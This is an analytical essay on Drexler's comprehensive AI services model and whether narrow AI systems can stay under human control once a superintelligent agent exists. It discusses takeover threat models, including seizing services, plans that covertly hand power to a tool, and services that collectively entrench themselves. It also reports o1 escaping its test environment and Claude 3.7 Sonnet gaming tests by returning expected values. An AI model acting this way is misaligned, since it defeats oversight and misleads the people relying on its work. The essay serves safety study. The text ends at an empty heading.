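# Whether many narrow AI systems can stay under human control alongside a superintelligence

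## The proposal, the objection and the terms of the dispute

Comprehensive AI services (CAIS) is a model of advanced artificial intelligence in which general capability comes from many task-specific systems, so no single machine needs all of it. Eric Drexler set out the model in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, both as a description of where AI development was heading and as advice on how to keep it safe. People would direct the collection of systems and get from it whatever they might have wanted from one all-purpose superhuman machine. The main doubt is what happens if someone builds such a machine anyway.

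Suppose a country runs several thousand specialised AI systems that read scans, design drugs, bridges and power plants, and look for intruders in computer networks. Each does its work far better than any human expert, and hospitals, firms and ministries decide what work to give it. Then a laboratory switches on a single system that outperforms people at nearly everything and pursues a goal of its own for years. A year later, the specialised systems are still running, and the question is whether those institutions still assign their tasks or the new system does.

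Hospitals and ministries might keep control of their narrow AI systems by using them to contain a superintelligence. Or the superintelligence might gain control of those systems by breaking in, by paying for it, or because tired officials asked it to take over. People who disagree about which outcome is likelier often also mean different things by "narrow", "agent" and "superintelligence", so these terms need to be defined first.

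### Services, agents and superintelligence

LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines an AI service as an AI system that delivers a bounded result for a task, using bounded resources and in bounded time. (LessWrong is an online forum where much of this dispute took place.) Once the task ends, the system seeks nothing further. The client may be a person or another program. Drexler's standard example is translation, where the system takes text in one language, returns it in another and stops. He also counts building a better translator as a service, because that job has an end too. The collection of services is "comprehensive" only because it includes the service of developing new ones. Whether bounded services can add up to general intelligence in this way is a separate question.

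"Agent" is harder to define. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a London talk that shares the report's title, Drexler (2018) conceded that nobody has a sharp definition. He was inclined to use the word for a system that plans, interacts with the world, and is best thought of as directed toward goals. A self-driving car fits that description, but it is also a service, since it takes a passenger to an address and is then finished. Because a system can be both, the distinction that matters is between systems whose task ends and systems whose goals stay open.

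The usual definition of superintelligence goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1966 imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Drexler thinks this definition conflates the ability to learn with the ability to solve problems. We call a child intelligent for learning fast and an expert intelligent for solving hard problems, which the expert could still do without being able to form new long-term memories. Software developers routinely separate the two abilities when they train a system, freeze it and ship a version that learns nothing while it works. Drexler therefore speaks of superintelligent-level capabilities, meaning performance far better than the best humans at a given task, whatever sort of system delivers it. A superintelligent agent is much more specific, a single system that far exceeds humans in nearly all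 domains and acts over long periods towards goals of its own.

### What "narrow" restricts

A narrow AI system is one that its developers have built for, or confined to, one task or family of tasks. Some narrow systems encode little knowledge, as the word "narrow" suggests. A Go program can beat the best human players without any information about chemistry or geography, or any representation of the fact that it is playing a game.

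A translator, by contrast, translates a chemistry textbook better if it has learned chemistry, and a novel better if it has learned about human motives. Drexler cites a 2016 Google system that handled twelve language pairs in one network of 278 million parameters, no more than the company had used for a single pair, and came reasonably close to the best single-pair models. The network held knowledge of many languages, but its task was still only to translate text. A system's task can be limited without limiting its knowledge, and vice versa.

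A system's permission to act is separate from its knowledge and the breadth of its task. A planning system might know a great deal about the world and work on something as wide as national defence, yet have permission only to put options in front of a minister. A system with a simple task and wide permission is more worrying. In his talk Drexler mentioned a learning system told to make money and given open, unchecked access to the internet, and he expected "nasty scenarios" from it. Its instructions don't limit how much money it should make or what it may do to get it. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, made a similar point to Drexler around 1990: a system could pursue a goal as small as playing the best possible game of chess by turning every accessible resource into chess-playing machinery. Even a task that can be described in a few words needs a budget and a stopping point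 to be bounded.

The distinction matters for the country with its thousands of systems because a system limited only by its permissions stops being narrow when nobody enforces them. Whoever steals the minister's credentials changes what the planning system may do, and for whom, without altering the knowledge built into it.

Human control means that people can in practice set the tasks, refuse a plan, and stop or replace any system, including the coordinator. The coordinator is whatever chooses, combines and supervises the services in a larger project, whether a person, an AI system or both. A project could employ many people without any of them controlling it. For example, *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes a network of AI agents that hires human experts for narrow or physical jobs while it alone sets the objectives.

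### Bostrom's single agent

Drexler was arguing against an older picture, best known from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). In that picture, an AI system becomes good at improving AI and improves itself until its abilities exceed those of any person and then those of human civilisation. People face it without comparable AI of their own.

Bostrom lists a set of strategically decisive skills, including hacking, social manipulation, strategic planning and technology development. He says an agent has a "superpower" in one of them only if it substantially exceeds the rest of the world combined, so at most one agent can hold a given superpower at a time. Drexler distinguishes superpowers from "supercapabilities", which are abilities that are enormous by present standards. Superintelligence guarantees supercapabilities, but whether it brings dominance depends on who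 else has them. For example, a system could be a far better hacker than anyone now alive and still hold no superpower if the defenders had equally good machines.

The argument that such an agent would seek power comes from *The superintelligent will* (Bostrom, 2012), which defends two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a very capable system need not have humane aims. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals.

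One agent might aim to prove as many theorems as possible, and another to cover a desert with solar panels. Both do better if they keep running, nobody edits their goals, they become more intelligent, their technology improves, and they control more resources. These are instrumental goals, which help with almost any long-term project. An agent that has them has a reason to resist being switched off and to seek control of several thousand superhuman services that belong to somebody else.

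Drexler accepts both the orthogonality thesis and the instrumental convergence thesis, but uses the first to limit the second. If any level of intelligence can go with any goal, it can go with the goal of translating this page and then stopping, and for that goal acquiring resources or surviving for a long time would be wasted effort. He points out that Bostrom's argument applies only to agents whose final goals concern the future. This seems right, but Drexler also grants that the human organisations and AI agents that use the services would pursue instrumental goals as eagerly as ever. Even if the services have no ambitions, whoever commands them may, so the argument about bounded tasks leaves open the question of command.

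### Where the 2019 report came from

*Reframing Superintelligence* began as a series of Google Docs that Drexler circulated between December 2016 and November 2018, largely in response to discussions among AI safety researchers. In several sections he responds directly to the book by Bostrom, who worked across the hall from him. Another part describes a method for getting trustworthy answers out of superintelligent systems that nobody trusts. Minsky, who chaired Drexler's doctoral committee, urged him to write it up around 1990, but Drexler put it off for more than 25 years.

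The result is forty loosely connected sections. Drexler apologises in the preface for making only a modest effort to harmonise their terminology, which may explain some of the later confusion about his claims. He makes a forecast and a recommendation. The forecast is that AI research, which already produces services, will produce more and better ones as it is automated, up to a superintelligent level. The recommendation is that developers deliberately keep to this pattern. The recommendation could be good even if the forecast is wrong, and vice versa.

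Early readers took the report seriously but were not convinced. The AI researcher Richard Ngo, who had discussed the model with Drexler several times, called the ideas important in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) but was sceptical of many of the conclusions. In *Book Review* (2019), Scott Alexander found the basic picture close to common sense but could not see what would stop people from eventually building the more effective agent anyway.

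### Three situations

Arguments about CAIS tend to slide between three situations, and a point that is sound in one of them can be irrelevant in another.

**Services exist before any superintelligent agent.** Drexler holds that broad superintelligent-level services "will (or readily could)" come first. The words in brackets weaken the claim considerably, since developers may choose not to build the services first even if they readily could. If they do, the hypothetical country will already have years of superhuman planning and network defence when the agent appears, and Bostrom's condition of a world without comparable AI will not hold. Alexander describes the hope that anomaly detectors would notice the rogue agent, strategic planners would work out how to get rid of it, and military research systems would supply the weapons. Having the services first improves the country's starting position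 but does not guarantee that it would win.

**An agent arises among the services.** Drexler thinks somebody will probably build a superintelligent agent "unless actively prevented", because many people want to and the services make it easier. A collection that can develop any AI system can develop a dangerous one. He adds that no clear line separates safe services from unsafe agents. In this situation the opponent is still a distinct system, with a builder and a date on which it first ran, and people can ask which services it has access to and cut off that access.

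**The services together come to behave as one agent.** In this scenario, nobody has built a superintelligent agent and none arrives from outside. Drexler reports that people in AI safety widely assumed that any set of rational AI agents is effectively a single agent, and he rejects this assumption. Systems that compete or criticise one another's proposals need not share a goal, and a user can consult one system or its rival, which would make no sense if they were one entity. But he accepts that closely coupled services might develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended, and he leaves the conditions for avoiding it to further study.

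Later work has made this third possibility more definite. Tomašev and colleagues use the term "patchwork AGI" for general capability that first appears in a network of agents, none of which is general. In their small-scale example, a group of agents produces a financial report. One searches for news and filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs the analysis, and an orchestrating agent assigns the work and writes up the result. They suggest that a better orchestrator could make a large network generally capable quite suddenly, and that people might not recognise the change at once. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026), which models populations of agents mathematically, gives a reason. In the model, an operator can trigger system-wide coordination by improving only the routing, the protocols or the clarity of the channels. No individual agent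 changes, so tests of individual agents don't detect the coordination. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites some experimental support from Riedl and colleagues, who found that groups of language models carried information about outcomes that no member could provide alone.

All of this concerns what a group can do. There is much less evidence on whether a group has goals. A city can build a metro that none of its inhabitants could build alone, but that does not imply the city would resist being switched off. Tomašev and colleagues say collective goals are possible, drawing on philosophers who treat corporations as agents with aims distinct from those of their members, but they do not claim that anyone has observed such goals in AI systems. If the services did develop collective goals, giving them a head start would not help, because the services themselves would be the problem.

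### The objection

A superintelligent agent could build and coordinate its own services, or it could gain control of the ones people run, whether by force, by deceit, by buying them or because people willingly delegate control to it. Human control would then last only until such an agent appeared, even if each service was safe by itself.

The strength of this argument depends partly on whether bounded services can supply general capability. If they cannot, there is no alternative to a general agent to defend. If they can, firms might still drop them once a single general agent did the same work more cheaply. The argument also depends heavily on who acts as coordinator, whether that person or system can really refuse a plan, and how much computing power, money and access a new agent could obtain in a world where others already hold superintelligent-level tools.

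Three things might stop it. The separate systems might not collude, that is, cooperate against their users to deceive them or gain power. Limits on authority might keep a service from carrying out orders from the wrong source. And people might have defences ready, which they would have to build before there was a superintelligent agent to interfere with the work.

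## How many bounded services could add up to general intelligence

No fixed list of services could match a general intelligence, because someone would eventually want something that isn't on it. Drexler therefore equates general intelligence with an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. A collection of services has that ability if some of the services can build, test and improve others.

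### From a request to a released system

Suppose a hospital in the hypothetical country buys a new kind of scanner and wants a system that finds early tumours in its images. The hospital describes what it wants in ordinary language. A service for interpreting requests then asks about anything unclear, such as how many false alarms the radiologists will tolerate, and turns the answers into a specification. Drexler's sketch of an engineering-design system uses two layers for this, one to hold the conversation and another to convert loose ideas into formal requirements.

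The next step is to search for an existing service that does the job or comes close. If a system for older scans comes close, it may need only some further training on images from the new machine. If nothing does, development services propose several designs, train them, score them against the specification and discard the ones that fail. Drexler's design system keeps abstracted versions of earlier designs in a shared library, so a component that already recognises organs can go straight into the new product.

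The best candidate then goes through testing, and the hospital receives a frozen version. Other services monitor it in use and collect its mistakes along with the radiologists' corrections. Development services train the next version on this data, test it and release it as a replacement.

Drexler's example of learning from use is the self-driving car. When he wrote, Tesla was producing about 100,000 cars a year with self-driving hardware. The company pooled their driving records and trained new software centrally, rather than having each car learn by itself. With N cars on the road, a given amount of experience accumulates in 1/N of the time, and each car bears 1/N of the training cost. Hospitals would benefit in the same way. If one hospital sees a rare tumour once a decade, a network of a hundred would see it about every five weeks. But any error that survives testing would also reach all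 hundred hospitals at once, which makes the testing very important.

Every stage here is a task that can end, including the supervisory ones Drexler lists, such as consulting the user, choosing a system and supplying it with computing power. Monitoring is harder to bound because it lasts as long as the product is in use, but developers could divide it into periods that each end with a report.

### Matching tasks to services

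With several thousand services, and requests coming from programs as well as people, nobody could read through the whole catalogue for each request. Drexler suggests matching requests to services with a standard deep learning technique. A neural network represents an image, a sentence or a product as a list of numbers, often hundreds of them, which serve as coordinates in a space with that many dimensions. Training places similar things close together. If tasks and services shared one such space, a request would land near the services that can fulfil it. The request's position would reflect the kind of task (vision, planning, language), the subject matter, the form of the output, and constraints such as speed or safety.

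If q is the vector for the request and k the vector for a service, a common measure of closeness is their cosine similarity:

cos(q, k) = (q · k) / (|q| |k|)

The score is 1 when the two vectors point the same way. It is almost always close to 0 for two random directions in a space with many dimensions, so a clearly positive score is informative. The matching system retrieves the services with the highest scores and can then check them against conditions that the score captures badly.

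Drexler pictures each service as a tile covering a region of this space, with larger tiles for broader services. The hospital's request might fall into a gap between the tiles for older scanners and pass to a layer behind them, where services can train a new system for a familiar kind of problem. These services cover wide areas but are slow the first time because they need data and computing power. Requests that this layer can't handle either would go to AI research services, which search through network designs, training methods and data sets. Those services are broader still and need even more resources.

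Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle to matching tasks with services. Drexler cites an algorithm that found the hundred nearest neighbours among more than ten million vectors within milliseconds on one processor, and Alibaba used it to recommend products at a scale of billions of items and customers. This is good evidence that a computer can find nearby items in an enormous catalogue, but weaker evidence that nearness predicts which service will do an unfamiliar task well, because a shop can learn from a vast record of past purchases and a new task has no record. Drexler thinks the picture of a tiled space would remain useful even if another way of matching worked better.

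A bigger difficulty is that many requests don't match any one service. If a ministry asks for half as many deaths from sepsis in its hospitals, something must first break the request into tasks that services can do. Drexler's main evidence that this is possible comes from human organisations. A chemical company employs organic chemists, mechanical engineers and financial managers who need little of one another's knowledge, and together they run a plant that none of them could run alone. Managing across these fields is a separate job that requires only a small part of what each specialist knows.

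He also cites a translation system from 2017. A managing component sent fragments of sentences to a few small networks out of a pool of thousands, and during training these networks came to specialise in particular features of grammar and meaning without anyone assigning the specialities. This division of labour allowed a model more than a thousand times larger, with only minor losses in efficiency. But engineers trained the specialists together as parts of one network with one purpose, so the result is better evidence for specialisation inside a machine than for separate products, each with its own tests and limits.

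### Improvement without a self-improving machine

I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which machines that are better than people at designing machines design still better ones. Later writers usually pictured a single system rewriting itself, but Drexler argues that the feedback loop doesn't need one. He assumes that advances in AI will make it possible to automate or speed up every human task, a bit at a time. That includes whatever people still do in AI research, so advances in AI will speed up the research and, in the limit, automate all of it.

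The conclusion follows, though it depends almost entirely on the first premise. Anyone who worries about superintelligence has already accepted that premise, so the argument is effective against the people Drexler was addressing. It doesn't show how fast any of this would happen.

AI research consists of loosely connected jobs, such as devising training algorithms, writing benchmarks, searching for better network designs and laying out chips, and none of them requires competence at everything. By 2017 researchers were already using learning systems to find better network designs and better versions of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network during training. But in 2019 Drexler still expected fundamentally new ideas to depend on people for some time.

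AI services can improve one another in a loop when the products of one improve the tools used by another. For example, a chip-design service produces a faster chip, which then runs a service that searches for network designs. That search finds a better network, which becomes the core of the next chip-design service. Both services have improved without changing themselves or needing the ability to do so. Services that develop services are themselves developed by such services, a regress that Drexler describes as "loopy, not infinite".

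One could reply that the laboratory as a whole now improves itself, whatever its parts are called. Drexler partly concedes this, allowing that "self-modification" is a natural term when new code automatically replaces the old inside something that people regard as one system. The practical difference is that each new version of a separate tool is fixed, so people can test it before they use it and keep the old one in case they need to go back. But the laboratory has to be set up to allow these checks. People in a hurry could connect the tools so that every new version goes live unexamined, and it would then be hard to say how the result differed from the self-improving machine.

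Drexler thinks the hurry is avoidable because basic research and applications are different activities. A new training method doesn't affect patients until somebody builds it into a medical product. People can therefore set the aims of the research and watch its results from outside the loop without slowing it down, and save their close attention for the products. This is plausible for the products. But the research systems might be among the most capable, and they would supply the components for everything downstream, so it matters a lot whether they stay confined to research.

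He also argues that in the usual takeover story, a machine becomes good at designing AI before it becomes good at planning to seize control, so for a while its developers own a tool that can build AI systems. They could use it to build services instead of sealing it up and letting it rewrite itself. That option seems to exist in the story, but its value depends on how long this period lasts and whether separate services would be competitive enough for developers to prefer them.

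### Why a bounded task gives no reason to seek power

None of this would help if each superhuman service were itself an ambitious agent. Drexler thinks they wouldn't be, because survival and resources are useful to a system only while it has something left to achieve.

Drexler's main example is machine translation, which improves with wider knowledge. In Google's system for twelve language pairs, researchers found that sentences with the same meaning in different languages lay close together in the network's internal representation, far from sentences with other meanings. Drexler takes this as a sign that the network represents meaning largely independently of any one language. But however much a translator knows, it has no goal to pursue once the translation is finished. Gaining another data centre tomorrow, or a guarantee that it will still be running next year, would not help it improve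 a translation that is due now.

The training examples, the scoring rule and the limits on computing power together determine the task, so nobody has to define translation formally to get this result. This is encouraging because most things people want from AI are about as hard to define as translation.

The bounded-task argument is limited because the orthogonality thesis implies only that a superhuman translator with no further aims is possible, not that training will produce one. Developers select systems by their output, and a system with a hidden longer-term aim could translate just as well during selection. Drexler answers that planning for other purposes uses computing power, so developers who penalise waste will tend to eliminate such planning. He gives Minsky the same reply.

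### Minsky's chess player

Minsky's chess player had a use for every accessible resource because its goal had no limits attached, so more hardware always helped a little. Drexler replies that practical services have deadlines and budgets. He states the conditions in words, but they are easy to write down. For a plan p, let V(p) be the value of the result, C(p) the resources used, H(p) the unintended effects that people would care about, and t(p) the time taken. Developers then look for a system whose plans maximise

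V(p) − aC(p) − bH(p), subject to t(p) ≤ T

where a and b are the weights they give to resources and side effects, and T is the deadline.

Suppose a game-playing system must move within three minutes. Taking over a data centre would take days, so it could not help with that move. Even if it took seconds, it might raise the chance of winning only from 99 to 99.1 per cent, and a large enough penalty on computing use would outweigh that gain. The penalty need not follow market prices, and developers can set it far above the real price of computing to keep a system small. Under these conditions, stronger optimisation makes the system stick more closely to its task, contrary to the common worry that stronger optimisation is always more dangerous. Drexler compares such a system to a racing car, which cannot carry a busload of passengers because it is designed only for speed.

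This answers Minsky for chess moves and translation, provided that the developers include in C(p) the resources the system takes as well as those its owner pays for. A system that steals computing time from strangers may add nothing to its owner's electricity bill. The developers could also catch the theft with H(p), if they had a good enough model of what people object to. Drexler proposes to train such models on the enormous written record of people's reactions to what others do. The model would be another service, and his reply to Minsky depends on it working well.

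Deadlines also give less protection the further away they are. If a system has ten years to find a cure for cancer, extra laboratories, more money and not being switched off would all help it succeed in that time. Drexler discusses this case in response to the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, who imagined a system that steals resources and kidnaps test subjects in order to cure cancer. Drexler answers that no single system should have the whole task. Some services would develop techniques, others would run experiments or model biological processes, and reviewers, regulators and competing projects would examine the proposals. A service with a short task, such as writing up last week's measurements, would have no reason to kidnap anyone. But some person or system would still have to coordinate the ten-year project, and that coordinator would still have the long-term goal.

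The large language models that people now use for translation can also write programs and plan journeys, which counts against Drexler's claim about efficiency. He wrote that an efficient translation system "will never plan a vehicle path", because unused abilities take too many resources to keep. That prediction was already in some tension with his view that a translator should know psychology and engineering, since such knowledge has many uses. The bounded-task argument still holds, because it concerns what a system pursues on each run, not what it can do. But an inability would have been a stronger protection, since it would remain even if somebody gave the system a different task.

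### Why many agents need not act as one

Even if no single service seeks power, the collection might. Drexler's case against treating a set of rational agents as a single agent starts from what it means to be rational. The usual standard comes from a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If an agent's choices satisfy a few consistency conditions, there is a function u, its utility function, such that the agent always picks the option with the highest expected utility:

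EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the possible outcomes of an option and p₁ to pₙ are their probabilities.

Drexler points out that these conditions for rationality are easy to meet. A system that never acts meets them, and so does one that acts only once, because a single choice cannot conflict with any other. A service can therefore be perfectly rational in this sense and have no goals beyond its current task.

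There is also no standard way to add up the utilities of several agents. Multiplying one agent's utility function by ten changes none of its choices, so we cannot infer from those choices how heavily to count that agent against another. And rational agents can end up with an outcome that is worse for all of them than some alternative. For example, two services on a shared computing cluster might each reserve spare capacity in case the other does so first, which slows both down. A single agent in charge of both jobs would release the capacity. Conflicts between services can also be useful to the people in charge. When one service proposes a bridge design and another is scored on the faults it finds, the engineers want the two to stay opposed.

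Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, diagrammed CAIS alongside other proposals for safe AI. A causal influence diagram is a graph in which squares stand for decisions and diamonds for utilities, the quantities that a decision-maker tries to increase. Solid arrows show causal influence, and dotted arrows show the information available for a decision. Their diagram of ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, has one agent with a row of actions and a row of rewards. The agent chooses each action to increase its total reward, so it may act now to gain a reward much later.

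In the CAIS diagram, each service makes its own decisions and has its own utility function, but the collection as a whole has none. Each service has limited resources and a short-term goal. One service's output can be another's input. For example, one might supply a model of the world, another might make plans, and a third might choose between those plans.

These diagrams also help show how a longer-term incentive could return. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that predicts share prices. If traders trust it, a prediction that a company will soon be worthless may bankrupt the company, and the system then gets full marks for accuracy. The danger appears in the diagram as a path from the system's answer, through the world, to its own score. The same check works on a planning service. If an expert scores each plan on paper, the path is short. If the score depends on how the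 finished project turned out a year later, the path runs through every service and official involved, and the planner can gain by influencing them. A service described as bounded may therefore have a long-term incentive just because of how its developers chose to score it.

The diagram cannot prove that the collection lacks goals, because whoever draws it decides in advance where the agents are. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that, although CAIS can be seen as a collection of agents, the overall system does not fit naturally into an agent-centred view. They add that the method has trouble with systems that change through self-modification or accidental breakage. Their simple model also leaves out the services that develop other services, which are the source of CAIS's generality.

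### Behaviour that nobody designed

Drexler does not treat any of this as a guarantee against unintended agent-like behaviour. His precedent is evolution, which produced humans from ancestors with much simpler minds, without a plan. Services also undergo selection, since users and firms keep some and scrap others.

He also grants that the collection would tend towards instrumental goals that its members lack. Useful software survives because people keep it running. Security services protect the integrity of other services, research services make the whole more capable, and successful services attract resources. Drexler calls these tendencies tropisms, after the way plants grow towards light, and notes that the world economy already shows all of them without having a will. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because nobody can switch off the world economy.

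Suppose one service in the hypothetical country allots computing time to the systems with the most users. Another steers hospital staff towards the systems that respond fastest, and a third delays replacing any system in heavy use. Each service finishes its task and stops. Together they would make a group of popular systems faster, more popular and harder to remove, although no service had that goal and no person had asked for it.

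Drexler wants two kinds of research on such cases. Engineers would work out how to build collections of services that are stable, reliable and transparent. Theorists who study agents would work out which arrangements could start to behave like dangerous agents. He expects services to interact in unwanted ways routinely, and he takes some comfort from this, because large failures usually follow smaller ones and developers would learn from the small ones. But they can learn only from failures that somebody notices. A group of systems that slowly becomes harder to replace might pass every test of its individual members, and the hospital would discover the problem only when it tried to replace one.

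## Whether general agents displace separate services

A vendor could offer the hospital one general agent to replace its forty separate services. The agent would read scans, schedule operations, order drugs and keep information on every patient, and it would cost less than the forty contracts together. If hospitals, firms and ministries all accept such offers, the safety of the separate services will no longer matter because nobody will be using them.

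Drexler thought buyers would have little reason to choose a general agent over separate AI services. One section of his Future of Humanity Institute report is titled "AGI agents offer no compelling value", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means a single agent that can improve itself to a superintelligent level. He compares such an agent with services that already exist, rather than with having no AI. People want results, such as a car driven or a theorem proved, and economic and military competition reward those results whatever kind of system produces them. If services already deliver the results, the agent's only added value is in what it does better.

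Drexler also doubted that an agent would be simpler to build. It would need to contain the equivalent of an automated research laboratory, so combining everything in one system saves no work. Its goals would have to motivate every useful task and nothing else. With separate components, developers can limit the information each one receives, compress a model until it retains little beyond its task, or restore an earlier saved version. He expected services to grow out of ordinary research and AGI to require conceptual breakthroughs.

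That last expectation has not held up well. Developers got broadly capable language models by scaling up ordinary training, and in 2023 Drexler conceded that this weakened his argument about complexity significantly, though not decisively. His point about added value is harder to dismiss, but it assumes that buyers want results one at a time. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a reader's guide to his work, lists several questions he says little about, including when people would still want agents. For example, an investor who wants to make money without working would want an agent rather than many separate services to manage.

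### The cost of waiting for people

The independent researcher Gwern makes a detailed case for agents in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool AI only computes answers, and people decide whether to act on them. A navigation app that shows a route is a tool, while a car that drives the route is an agent.

Gwern's first argument is economic. If people take up a fraction h of the time in a process, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times faster, a limit known as Amdahl's law. If a trading firm's human overseer accounts for half the delay, faster software can at most double the firm's speed. Suppose the hospital's software takes one minute per scan and a radiologist takes nine minutes to check the result. Infinitely fast software would cut the total only from ten minutes to nine, while dropping the check would cut it to one.

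People may also stop adding anything useful to the work of AI systems. In "advanced chess", a person and a program play as a team. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders, but later the humans mostly picked among moves that programs suggested. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided games. Chess is a favourable case for this argument, though, because winning is the only aim and the result is soon clear. A ministry might have other aims, and accept delays to keep an official in the process who can reject a decision.

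The second argument is that agents learn better. Doctors who can stop a trial once the result is clear may need only a fraction of the patients that a trial of fixed size would. A network gets more out of the same computing power if it can choose which part of an image to study, which examples to train on, or when to consult a database. Gwern also gives what the essay calls a trivial proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always restrict itself to giving answers. This assumes the agent has had enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The proof seems right about performance, but it doesn't address safety.

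Gwern's arguments also partly miss CAIS, because Drexler never confined services to giving advice. A self-driving car acts, and so does a program that decides which part of a scan to enlarge, but both tasks end. The arguments show that services which act will tend to beat services which only advise, but not that a system gains anything from goals that never end. They do more to weaken the case that humans can keep control, since the pressure to remove slow human approvers is just as strong when the task is bounded.

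Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that training AI systems to be more effective makes them more agent-like whether or not developers want that, and that developers do want it because customers and investors are asking for agents. They cite an OpenAI model, o1, that broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. Another example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected values instead of solving the problem. Both systems were still working on their assigned tasks, so neither case is evidence of a lasting goal, but both show that a task with a clear end can still leave a system with a wide choice of methods.

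Stuart Armstrong's argument in *Tools want to become agents* applies even to a system that only writes plans. Suppose the ministry asks a planning tool for the most effective way to halve deaths from sepsis with the ministry's resources. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be much smarter than anyone on the staff. So the best plan, for almost any goal, makes heavy use of the tool as an agent with that goal. The plan could do this without saying so openly, by having officials consult the tool at every step and follow its advice.

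A commenter objected that a tool told to do a finite job and stop would not create an agent that never stops. The reply was that "suggest a plan and stop" limits only the tool's own activity, and the plan can still include creating an agent. I find the reply convincing on that point, but an official who reads the plan can reject it, and a rival planner can point out how much power it hands over. Armstrong himself called the argument "somewhat weaker" than a related one about AI systems with modest goals, and said the real question was still how far such a toy example generalises.

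### Work that does not come apart

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo uses his own critique as an example of work that he thinks would be hard to divide among services. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he wrote, and he doesn't see how one service could hold that understanding while another wrote the essay. Engineers could let a system learn its own division of labour, but people might then not know what each part was for. Ngo thinks CAIS depends on each service having a known task. Without that requirement, we could call each lobe of a human brain a service, and the combination would be as dangerous as any other agent.

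Handing work from one service to another also introduces errors. If a project has 50 handovers and each goes right 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the whole project succeeds only about 61 per cent of the time (0.99 to the power of 50). A checker that catches nine errors in ten raises this to about 95 per cent. Handovers also create places where somebody can inspect the work, so whether dividing it helps overall depends on how good the checking is.

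Even where tasks can be separated, Ngo expects services to need many of the same abilities. A legal service and a medical one both have to read, reason and plan, and it may take less work to build those abilities once. It would take even less if the shared system could learn new tasks as quickly as people do, without retraining. He argues that such a system would be the kind of general system people were originally worried about, rather than a service.

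Ngo summed up his objections as a dilemma in which powerful services are hard to make safe individually, and weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. He still expected services to replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system. But he thought unified agents would later overtake the collection of services because their internal structure would be more efficient.

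Soares reached a similar conclusion in a 2022 review of other people's safety plans. If developers split AI into separate systems, he expects either that none will have the core of general intelligence, so they won't matter, or that one will have enough of it to bring back the whole problem of controlling a superintelligence. Even if people could eventually make the world safe with separate systems, he expects somebody's undivided system to surpass theirs before they finish.

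Drexler responds by accepting powerful services. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a retrospective from early 2026, he says his arrangement works with superintelligent-level ability in every role, because safety comes from limited tasks, rival proposals and outside review. This avoids the side of Ngo's dilemma in which services are weak, but it makes safety depend heavily on those checks. It also doesn't answer Soares's objection about timing, since a developer who skips the checks may reach that level of ability first.

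### The generalist as one more specialist

Drexler's 2019 report came out a month before OpenAI's paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023) argues that he therefore missed foundation models, large models that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses. The report gave readers the impression that developers would train a separate model from scratch for each task in the economy.

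Drexler replied that general ability makes specialisation easier, because developers can turn one broad model into a translator or a programming assistant with a little extra training or a set of instructions. He developed the idea in *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025), where he describes the large general model as one more specialist, which understands requests, keeps track of context and delegates, much as the main contractor on an aircraft coordinates suppliers without making every part. His example is Biomni, a Stanford system in which a language model directs 150 specialised biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases.

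He also has an argument from cost. The computing power needed to train a model grows roughly with its number of parameters, N, times the amount of training data, D. Developers get the best results by increasing the two together, so

training cost ∝ N × D ∝ N²

A model a tenth of the size therefore costs about a hundredth as much to train. The budget for training one model with 500 billion parameters would pay for 100 models with 50 billion each, or 10,000 with 5 billion. Together, the 100 models would have ten times as many parameters as the single large model, and each would be cheaper to run.

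Ngo's point about shared faculties reduces this advantage. If 90 per cent of each 50-billion-parameter model is used for things every specialist needs, such as grammar and basic reasoning, each has 5 billion parameters left for its own subject. Together, the 100 models hold 500 billion parameters of specialist knowledge plus one useful copy of the shared 45 billion, hardly more than the single large model. If the shared part is only half, they hold about five times as much as the large model. Specialists have this advantage only if their subjects really differ, and the calculation leaves out the cost of finding data and experts for each subject.

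Drexler acknowledges those other costs and thinks AI assistance is reducing them. His evidence that the industry is already reorganising is weaker. The essay's figures for savings come from an AI-written summary that he hadn't checked, and he tells readers not to cite it as fact. The 2026 retrospective calls systems with many components "dominant", but the 2024 source it quotes says only that they increasingly produce the best results. *Beyond Monoliths* (2025) argues against relying on one model because no single model can be the best at every task. Even if that is true, a general agent could displace most services if it were good enough and easier to buy.

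In *How lumpy AI services?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2019) considered the related question of who would own AI services. He recalled Marx and Engels's prediction that one monopolist would take over each industry and that the monopolists would then merge. AI services are lumpy if capability comes in a few large pieces and smooth if it comes in many small ones. Thousands of suppliers could each improve one product if services are smooth, but whoever owns the biggest piece could supply most of the economy if they are lumpy. Foundation models look lumpy to build and smooth to use, since a few companies can afford to train the largest ones and almost anyone can adapt them.

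### Storms, proofs and code

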